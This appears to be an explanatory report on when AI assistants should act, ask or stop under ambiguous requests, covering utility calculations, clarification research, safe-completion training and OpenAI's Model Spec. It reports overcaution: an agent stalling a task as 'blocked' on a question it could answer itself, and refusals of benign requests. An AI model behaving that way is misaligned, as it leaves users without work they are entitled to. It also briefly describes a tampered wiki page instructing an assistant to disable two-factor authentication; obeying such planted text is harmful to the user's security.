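Carberry preferred having the system commit to the most likely plan over having it ask many questions. Van Beek and Cohen reply that a system that commits early will sometimes choose the wrong plan, and the user will then have to correct it. Answering a yes-or-no question is easier than correcting a wrong assumption, because to correct it the user must work out from the reply which plan the system had in mind, and some users won't notice the mistake at all. Van Beek and Cohen offered this as a hypothesis in their 1991 paper.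 *From plan critiquing to clarification dialogue for cooperative response generation* (van Beek, Cohen and Schmidt, 1993), a follow-up, reports a trial implementation for course advising.

The procedure doesn't take into account how likely each plan is or how much a mistake would matter. A single far-fetched plan with a different label triggers a question. The program also treats a slightly better alternative the same as a dinner that the guest can't eat, and asks about both.

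### When to wait, ask or act

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), added probabilities and the downsides of each action. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the user's email and helped schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

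Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not. The expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and the formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| Option | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
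| do nothing | 0.1 | 1 |
| ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| act | 1 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act if p is above 0.8. If it cannot ask, it should act when p is above 0.4.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, and this lowers the utility of asking by a further 0.2, the two thresholds meet at 0.4 and asking is never the best option. If an unwanted action has a utility of 0 instead of 0.4, the program should ask before acting until p reaches about 0.89.

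Horvitz let users set the two thresholds directly, but noted that anyone who does so is implicitly assuming some set of utilities.

LookOut had other ways to limit the harm from a wrong guess. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week, which is close to what the skeptical rule recommends. It also waited before offering help, and waited longer after long messages because they took users longer to read. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Timing also matters for agents that work through long tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work.

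### Payoffs for the folder

LookOut's calculation covered one goal that the user either had or didn't have. The same calculation works for several readings of what the user wants. Suppose the assistant must decide what to do about the 40 drafts. A designer gives it 10 points for handling the whole folder exactly as the user wanted and subtracts c points for asking a question.

| Action | Reading A (0.6) | Reading B (0.3) | Reading C (0.1) | Expected payoff |
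|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete the drafts | 10 | 4 | −100 | −2.8 |
| move the drafts to an archive | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6.3 |
| ask, then do what the user wants | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c |

Deleting the drafts is exactly right under A and leaves the job unfinished under B. Under C, it destroys files the user wanted to keep. The expected payoff of deleting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8. Archiving is never exactly right, but it does no lasting harm, so it is the better choice if the assistant can't ask. Asking is better still if c is below 3.7.

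Now suppose the assistant learns something that makes C much less likely, and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. Deleting is now worth 6.92 and archiving 6.33, so an assistant that can't ask should delete. Asking is still the best option if c is below 3.08.

If A stays twice as likely as B, deleting is better than archiving only when the probability of C is below about 1.5 percent. The original probability that the user wants the drafts deleted is 0.9, so a commitment threshold of 0.85 would have allowed deletion, the worst of the three actions. With these payoffs, the threshold should be about 0.985. Few models estimate probabilities well enough to distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent, which is a reason to archive even when the calculation slightly favors deletion. Minimax regret, which ignores the probabilities, would choose archiving over deletion in both cases.

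The table leaves out anything the assistant might learn by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this by adding the expected benefit of acting again after the user's correction. If the assistant archives the drafts and says so, the user may reply that the old finals should go too, and the assistant can then do that. Archiving is therefore worth more than 6.3 if the user is likely to respond. Under reading C, a correction doesn't help after permanent deletion, because the drafts are already gone.

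But corrections can be uninformative. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played the manager in planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, while an agent asked them questions and proposed plans. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. A language model playing the same role left out the fact in only 7 percent of replies. An assistant that relies on corrections may therefore still have to ask a question.

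### Choosing the question

One common way to choose a question is by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Uncertainty is measured by entropy. If R is the user's true reading, which has probability P(r) of being r, the entropy is

H(R) = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r)

It is zero if the assistant is certain and one bit if two readings are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

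IG(q) = H(R) − Σ P(a | q) × H(R | q, a)

The sum covers every possible answer a. If each reading determines the answer to a yes-or-no question, the gain is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, as *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes. The gain is zero if the assistant already knows the answer.

With the original probabilities, the folder request has an entropy of about 1.3 bits. Suppose the assistant may ask one question before it either deletes or archives the drafts, and will deal with the old finals later.

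| Question | Expected information gain | Expected payoff after the answer | Improvement over archiving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean the final reports as well?" | 0.97 bits | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| "Should I delete them or archive them?" | 0.47 bits | 7.8 | 1.5 |

The question about the final reports gives twice as much information, because it splits the probabilities 0.6 to 0.4. The other question splits them 0.9 to 0.1 but is worth more, because it prevents a 100-point loss.

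A question can also be informative without affecting the action. If the assistant has already ruled out C, the question about the final reports still provides 0.92 bits, but the answer won't change what happens to the drafts, because deleting them is best under both A and B.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Its example has two unknown facts, each either true or false. The first is equally likely to be true or false, and a wrong guess about it incurs a loss of 0.002. The second is true with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess about it incurs a loss of 1. Asking about the first gives 1 bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.001. Asking about the second gives only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1, a hundred times as much. Choosing by information gain means asking about the first, and the ratio between the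 two reductions grows without limit as the loss from a wrong guess about the first fact shrinks toward zero.

In practice the two criteria often agree. *Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) compared them on 2,000 partly completed medical interviews, using the same candidate questions for both. One criterion was to pick the question that would most reduce uncertainty, and the other was to pick the question that would most reduce risk, weighted by severity. They led to different questions in 11.4 percent of cases, which is often enough to matter for a system that advises patients.

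Tang and colleagues built a benchmark, Ask2Decide, to test whether language models ask about facts that affect a decision. Each of its 43 planning tasks hides several facts from the agent. A solver calculates which of them would change the best plan, and many of these have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that wouldn't change the plan. In a task about blending candy, for example, the best recipe depends on the price of maltose but not on the price of glucose syrup. An agent that doesn't know the current price of glucose syrup would expect a profit of $3,250 instead of $2,800, but it has no reason to ask because the answer wouldn't change the recipe.

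Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before proposing a plan, they learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of their irrelevant twins. On the larger tasks, their questions did not favor the facts that mattered. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on most of the larger tasks and still learned only 37 percent of the relevant facts.

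The alternative to information gain is to choose questions by the value of their answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model do the calculation directly. If V is the expected payoff of the best action now and V(a) is the expected payoff of the best action after answer a, the net value of question q is

Σ P(a | q) × V(a) − V − c

The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would answer and how each possible answer would change those probabilities. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question's net value is positive.

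In one test, the model had to identify an animal or diagnose a disease with yes-or-no questions. A correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. Dong and colleagues compared their method with rivals that asked a fixed number of questions, asked until their confidence reached a threshold, or asked none. They tuned these rivals separately for each question cost. The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

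| Cost per question | Value of information | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold of 0.9) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold of 0.9) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold of 0.5) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The method needed no tuning and performed best when each question carried a small penalty. When the penalty was large, it did worse than asking nothing. The method asks only when the estimated benefit exceeds the penalty, so with accurate estimates this shouldn't happen on average. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases, which accounted for most of the points, than for animals.

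### Prompting a model to notice a vague request

The simplest way to make a language model ask more sensibly is to change its instructions. Agents often report a single confidence score, which can be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague. Only a vague request is a reason to ask the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the model report two numbers at each step, request uncertainty and action confidence. Request uncertainty ranges from 0 (the user has specified everything) to 1 (critical details are missing), and 0.5 means the model would be guessing at a preference. Action confidence is how likely the chosen action is to help. The model gives its request uncertainty before it chooses an action, and must ask for clarification if the number is 0.5 or more.

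Matsnev tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on simulated shopping and household tasks. He made half of the tasks vague by removing details, for example by changing "put a mug on the desk" to "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about a vague task received the full instruction. The table shows the average F1 score, which combines the share of vague tasks that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were about vague tasks.

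| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| one confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| one confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| separate scores for the request and the action | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The separate scores helped considerably, but accuracy is more revealing than F1 here, because half the tasks were vague and an agent that asked about every task would get an F1 of about 0.67. With separate scores, the agents correctly decided whether to ask in roughly 68 percent of household tasks but only 49 percent of shopping tasks, which is no better than chance.

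The extra instructions also lowered average task success across all the models and benchmarks, including some benchmarks with no vague tasks, from 28.6 percent with one score to 27.0 percent with two. GPT-5.1 dropped much further on a set of realistic website tasks, from 32.1 to 19.2 percent. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution". In the runs he inspected, the agent spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was vague and little on choosing an action. The models were also overconfident with every method.

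### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Training can teach a model what to ask as well as when. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a clarifier, to work alongside a separate agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, such as a database lookup, the clarifier either stays silent or asks the user one question.

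Calculating the true expected information gain would require considering every goal a user could have and every possible reply. During training, however, the researchers know the user's goal, so they use a simpler reward. Let G be the goal written out in L tokens (words or pieces of words), x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the reply. The reward is

(1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

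The reward measures how much the exchange increases the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Asking nothing gives a reward of zero. For each situation, the clarifier proposes several questions, a simulated user answers them, and training makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the gray leather sneakers adds no information and earns a reward of −0.05, while asking how they want to pay reveals the gift card and earns 0.65.

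The first version of the simulated user answered vague questions such as "Is there anything else?" by revealing the next part of the goal, so the clarifier learned to ask almost only vague questions. Deng and colleagues replaced it with a simulator that gives details only in reply to specific questions.

The clarifier was trained on simulated customer service for a shop, then tested with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

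| Clarifier | Average success | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
| a larger model without this training | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| the trained small model | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points. That is fewer than three tasks per agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the reward mattered. When the researchers trained a clarifier on another model's ratings of the clarifier's questions, one agent succeeded on 8.0 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 14.3 percent with no clarifier.

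The design has a serious weakness for agents that can do lasting damage, because the clarifier asks questions only after a tool call. In one case, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have meant the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked what the limit covered. The reward also depends on how much a reply reveals about the goal, not on how much harm a mistake would do. An office assistant trained this way might learn to ask for a long folder name before asking whether deletion should be permanent.

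### Rewarding questions that lead to the right answer

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that trains a model to think, ask or answer, and rewards a question for its effect on the final answer. The method combines two rewards with a score for the answer itself.

A counterfactual reward trains the model to choose what to ask. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted. The reward is the log probability with the reply minus the log probability without it. If the reply has no bearing on the answer, the reward is close to zero, even if the reply reveals a lot about the user.

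A second reward teaches the model when to ask, using labels that say which training questions are ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test used questions about financial tables, 16 percent of them ambiguous. In one, the user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table had figures for two years. A model that had been prompted, but not trained, to ask clarifying questions requested "more context", received the same question again, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

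The table shows how each version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model performed. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| told to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| told to choose between asking and answering | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
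| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the counterfactual reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Instructions alone made the model ask more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. Each reward improved what it was meant to improve. When the model being trained scored its own questions, instead of a frozen copy scoring them, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23 percent of the ambiguous questions.

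Clear questions are much more common in this test, so although CIGAsk asked for clarification on only 26 percent of them, about three in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. The same method did better with a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81 percent of the ambiguous questions and 3 percent of the clear ones.

### Questions that do not help

An unnecessary question can make the result worse as well as annoy the user. Li and colleagues also tested a model that had to ask something before every answer. Its answers scored 0.177, compared with 0.312 for the model that never asked. When Deng and colleagues varied the number of questions their clarifier could ask, success was highest at an intermediate limit. They suspect that redundant exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

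Leading questions cause a different problem, because the user may agree without thinking. Suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I go ahead and delete the drafts?" A user who meant A or B says yes. A user who meant C should say no, but suppose half of these users are in a hurry and say yes anyway. After a yes, the probability of C is still about 5 percent. Deleting the drafts then has an expected payoff of 2.3, compared with 6.3 for archiving, so the assistant should archive them even though the user approved the deletion. Deletion is better only if fewer than about 14 percent of the users who meant C would say yes by mistake. "Should I delete them or archive them?" is safer, because the user can't answer it without choosing.

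Li and colleagues found that their models' faulty questions were most often ones that the model answered itself, without waiting for a reply, or that just restated the request. Removing the reward for when to ask roughly doubled the rate of faulty questions.

Users may not notice when a question has failed to help. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect users of language models, found that being asked can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer with unresolved problems. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant asks good questions. The study recommends keeping the assistant's remaining assumptions open to examination, which the office assistant could do by listing the files it is about to delete.

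Finally, the user may not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software engineering, contrasts two unhelpful questions. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer provides little guidance. The answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might be useful, but a typical user doesn't know it. An agent can often look up such information itself, and Deng and colleagues told their clarifier not to ask about anything the agent's tools could retrieve.

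Simulated users usually know what they want, so a model trained with them gets little practice with people who don't. The quality of the simulator also affects what the model learns. Li and colleagues tried a weaker simulator, which answered correctly in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with it asked for clarification on 46 percent of the ambiguous questions, down from 87 percent.

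A designer can also account for the chance that the user doesn't know what should happen to the folder. If that chance is 50 percent, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.3 − c, or 8.15 − c. Asking then beats archiving only if c is below 1.85, half the original limit. This assumes that users who don't know will say so. A user who guesses may lead the assistant to delete the wrong files, so the question should offer "not sure" as an answer, in which case the assistant can still archive the drafts.

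## Acting when the user cannot be asked

Even a well-chosen question doesn't help if the user is asleep or on a plane, and sometimes an interruption would do more harm than the mistake it might prevent. In these cases the assistant has five options: do the part of the task that is the same under every reading of the request, take a step it can reverse, answer several readings at once, act on the most likely reading and state the assumption, or stop.

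Under the skeptical rule, the assistant does only what all plausible readings of the request have in common. Suppose a user writes "send the quarterly figures to the team" just before boarding a flight. "The team" could mean the five people on the project or the whole department of fifty, which includes those five. The five should get the figures under both readings, so the assistant can send them now and leave the other 45 people for later. If the user meant the department, those 45 get the figures a few hours late, but nobody sees figures they shouldn't. The rule works well when one reading contains another. If "the team" could mean five people in sales or five in finance, the assistant can prepare the message but can't send it to anyone.

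An assistant can do more without knowing which reading is right if its actions are reversible. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which publicly sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to archive the emails instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. If the user were away, the assistant could archive the emails and leave the subscriptions alone. But being able to reverse an action doesn't help if nobody notices the mistake in time. For example, a voucher in an archived email may expire before anyone restores the email.

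When the user wants information, the assistant can often answer several readings of the request at once. If asked for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget, it can return one list for each reading. Choosing between two lists takes the user no longer than answering a question would. However, each added reading makes the reply longer, and the approach rarely works for actions, since an assistant can't both delete a file and keep it.

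An assistant can complete the whole task by acting on the most likely reading and stating its assumption. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business trip from San Francisco to London, and the assistant says it will assume they prefer non-stop flights. If it couldn't reach the user and seats were running out, it could book a refundable non-stop ticket and put the assumption at the top of the confirmation. Stating the assumption protects the user only if they read it while a wrong assumption is still easy to correct. It wouldn't help if the assistant had already permanently deleted a database it assumed the user no longer needed.

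Stopping makes sense when every useful step could do serious harm and a delay would do little harm. In an example from OpenAI, a user sends an assistant to an internal wiki page for new security procedures. The instructions there are to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Someone may have tampered with the page, so the assistant should change nothing until the user confirms.

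An assistant that stops too readily wastes the user's time. Willison (2026) quotes the reviewer Theo Browne, who asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. Two hours later the work was "blocked" pending Browne's answer on which of two video files one of the model's own subagents was writing clips to. Browne had no way of knowing, but the model could presumably have checked, or picked one and noted its choice.

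The user can prevent some of these problems by agreeing on limits with the assistant before leaving. The 2025 Model Spec calls this a scope of autonomy, which covers which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the assistant has to pause. For the London trip, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the assistant stops until somebody renews the scope. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, because users then approve requests blindly.

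### Judging the answer instead of the user

Sometimes the user is available but there is little point in asking, because the people whose intentions matter most would lie. Someone who wants to hurt people with explosives will say they are planning a fireworks display.

Developers traditionally trained models to judge the user's intent from the request, then either answer in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this can fail badly. In its example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise. It refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

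OpenAI used a method called safe completion for GPT-5, which focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of classifying the user's intent. In the first of two training stages, the model learns from examples in which another model consulted the written safety policy before answering. These examples teach it to choose among a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that explains why and suggests alternatives.

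In the second stage, the model practices on more requests and receives a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The overview gets 0.6 overall and the other two get 0.1 each, so the model learns to give overviews.

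This is skeptical about intent in much the same way as the office assistant is about the drafts. The fireworks question could come from a display operator, a physics student or someone building a bomb, so the answer can contain only what is safe to give to all three. GPT-5 left out the currents, battery types and wiring. It referred the user to the relevant safety standards, a licensed pyrotechnician and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template with no numbers.

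OpenAI's policy is less strict than the skeptical rule, which would leave out anything that could help a criminal at all. The policy forbids only answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may, for example, give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use. The reward also lets the model trade some safety for helpfulness. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets a higher reward than the overview, although its safety score implies a minor violation.

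Intent still matters if the user reveals that it is harmful. The model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask a general question that the policy would otherwise allow. A stated good purpose is weaker evidence because, as Yuan and colleagues note, attackers often present harmful requests as security research or coursework.

### What safe completion gains and what it costs

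Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests on sensitive topics to compare the two kinds of training. They sorted the requests into benign, malicious and dual-use (those that could serve good or bad ends). They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways.

GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. In the experimental pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and slightly more helpful, which showed that the training itself contributed. Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. The one setback was a slight drop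 in safety on malicious requests about illegal activity.

Another language model did that grading, so the researchers also had people compare answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Models compared | Answers rated safe: refusal training | Answers rated safe: safe completion | Refusal-trained model judged more helpful | Safe-completion model judged more helpful |
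|---|---|---|---|---|
| experimental pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Legitimate users with dual-use questions can still get less useful answers from GPT-5 than from o3. A licensed display operator who asked o3 the fireworks question in the right words got the numbers immediately, while GPT-5 gives the same operator a list of places to look them up. The helpfulness scores leave out this loss because they average only answers graded safe. o3's full answer would presumably have been graded unsafe and excluded, however useful it was to the operator.

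The reviewers' comparison included such answers, but it combined benign, dual-use and malicious requests, so it doesn't show how often people with good reasons for asking a dual-use question preferred the full answer. The reviewers were also judging somebody else's request and didn't need the information themselves. Other legitimate users benefit, because a clumsily worded question that would once have been refused now gets at least a partial answer.

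*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive while preserving the boundary between answering and refusing. The model still has to decide which requests to refuse, so a wrong guess about the user can still leave them without an answer.

### What the written rules require

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

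Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 version is therefore still a useful guide to OpenAI's approach, even where phrases have changed. Under that version, the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. An agent unsure of the user's goals should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low.

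These instructions don't amount to a single rule for every kind of uncertainty:

| Situation | Instruction | Version | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the request leaves out a minor detail | assume the preferences of an "average, reasonable human being" | 2025 | act on the best reading |
| the question is ambiguous | cover the possible meanings if possible | 2026 | answer several readings |
| an agent is unsure of the user's goals | minimize expected irreversible costs | 2025 | weigh probability against harm |
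| doubts about side effects remain | make assumptions that are acceptable "across plausible scenarios" | 2025 | skeptical rule |
| two of the highest-level rules conflict | do nothing | 2025 | stop |

None of these is credulous in the strict sense, since no instruction lets the assistant act on any reading that fits. The 2025 instruction to assume that users mean well comes closest. Under it, the assistant should simply help someone who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, even though that person might have many different motives. Under the Spec, the assistant should mostly choose the most likely or most charitable reading when the only question is how to help, and be more skeptical when an action could do lasting harm.

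That division has exceptions. One of the 2025 examples is the question "Is the tooth fairy real?", which could come from a curious adult or from a parent with a child listening. The recommended reply is that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't. This is a skeptical answer because it suits both situations, but very little is at stake, and a curious adult doesn't get a straight reply. In the other direction, minimizing *expected* irreversible losses permits an action with a small enough chance of a permanent loss. The skeptical rule forbids that action as long as the reading under which the loss occurs remains in the plausible set.

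The 2026 version of the Spec adds a warning against too much interpretation. Mowshowitz quotes its statement that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The assistant may raise this possibility, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. If the user has clearly asked for the email to go out tonight and then gone to bed, this guidance seems to support sending it, even though sending is irreversible, because the instruction has only one plausible reading and the doubt is about whether the user will still agree with it in the morning.

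The new version also has a subsection on context. According to Newsroom America, it explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of the user. In the quarterly figures case, past emails might show that "the team" has always meant the same five people. By Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use such evidence without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of the request. So if this message said "the whole team, including the regional offices", the model should follow that wording rather than the past usage.

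Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the gap. A document centered on character leaves more of the choice between credulous and skeptical behavior to the model's judgment. In 2025, OpenAI defended specific defaults by arguing that working everything out from general principles on the fly is impractical and makes the model less predictable. A user who leaves an agent running overnight has good reason to value predictability. But a list of defaults can't cover every case, and OpenAI itself now puts more weight on judgment.

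Both documents set out how their developers want models to behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How cautious the default should be

In 2025, the section on controlling side effects was a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers could override. In October 2026 it became a user-level rule, which still applies by default but which a user can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged it to make no functional difference, given what users could already do.

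The underlying dispute is about attitudes to risk, which vary even among people who want the same things. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report partly funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate each planning a dinner. Both like a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, but the new one doesn't take reservations, and each has about a 50 percent chance of getting in. The mediocre one will certainly have a table. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one.

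Suppose the new restaurant is worth 22 points to each of them, the mediocre one 10, and no dinner 0. The gamble has an expected value of 11, so someone who cares only about the average would take it. Kate cares more about avoiding the worst outcome. If she weights the good outcome at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the gamble is worth only 8.8 to her, and the mediocre restaurant is the better choice for her. An assistant that knew their tastes and the probabilities, but not their attitudes to risk, couldn't choose correctly for both.

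Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think about such an assistant. It could be a proxy, which represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. Or it could be an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or tightly limits to produce good results. Human professionals include both types. A personal assistant mostly does what the client wants, while a lawyer also has to follow the profession's rules.

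The case for a cautious default starts from the evidence that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations. If the assistant knows nothing about a user, it is more likely to match them by being careful. People also seem to place a special value on certainty. In a classic experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people make two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing
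- an 11 percent chance of $1 million, or a 10 percent chance of $5 million

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Yet in both choices, switching from the first option to the second trades an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so someone who maximized expected utility would switch both times or neither time. In the first choice, though, switching introduces a chance of getting nothing where there was none. Similarly, many users would pay more to eliminate the last 1 percent chance of losing a file than to reduce the chance from 11 percent to 10.

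The harm from too much boldness is also harder to repair than the harm from too much caution. Besides the risk to the user, Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an AI with reckless attitudes can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability.

The developer's exposure to lawsuits is also a reason to distrust a cautious default. A developer is much more likely to be sued over a deleted database than over a dull dinner, so it may make the assistant more cautious than users would choose, although competition from bolder products pushes the other way. Attitudes to risk also vary widely. A default that suits the average user will still send Nate to the mediocre restaurant every time, even though he knows the odds and prefers the gamble. If the assistant is supposed to represent him, choosing the safe restaurant overrides his preference, even if it does him no harm.

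Small losses from caution can also add up. Over 100 independent dinners, Nate's strategy would produce about 1,100 points on average, compared with 1,000 for Kate's, and it would do worse than hers only about 18 percent of the time. Over 1,000 dinners, that figure falls to about 0.2 percent. An assistant that makes thousands of small decisions for one user is in a similar position, and playing safe each time will almost certainly leave the user worse off overall. The argument doesn't extend to a loss so large that the user can't continue afterwards, such as the loss of a company's only copy of its records, because no number of small gains would make up for it.

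That difference suggests using more than one default. For small, frequent choices whose results average out, the assistant should go by expected value unless it has evidence that the user is like Kate. For losses the user couldn't recover from, it should be cautious unless the user has explicitly accepted the risk. Asking users about imaginary gambles during setup may not reveal which type they are, because Clatterbuck and colleagues find that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. The user's past choices in similar situations would be better evidence.

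The assistant may also find an action that suits both attitudes. If the mediocre restaurant allows free cancellation, the assistant can book a table there and still let the user try the new place first. This guarantees Kate a dinner and gives Nate a chance at a better one. If the booking fee were non-refundable, the assistant would have to know whether the user was more like Kate or Nate.

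## Testing whether an assistant acts and asks at the right times

After deciding when an assistant should act, ask or stop, a designer has to test whether it does. The test needs both clear requests, where acting is right, and unclear ones, where a detail is missing or two details conflict. With only one kind, an assistant could get a perfect score by never asking or by always asking.

Clear and unclear requests work best in pairs that differ in one detail, like the AmbiK kitchen tasks. With the folder of reports, the clear request might be "delete the superseded drafts" and the unclear one "delete the old reports". If the assistant behaves differently on the two, that detail is most likely the reason. An assistant that always acts, or always asks, gets exactly half of the tasks right.

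An assistant can make two errors on such a test:

- The unneeded-stop rate is the share of clear tasks on which it asks or stops.
- The missed-stop rate is the share of unclear tasks on which it acts without asking.

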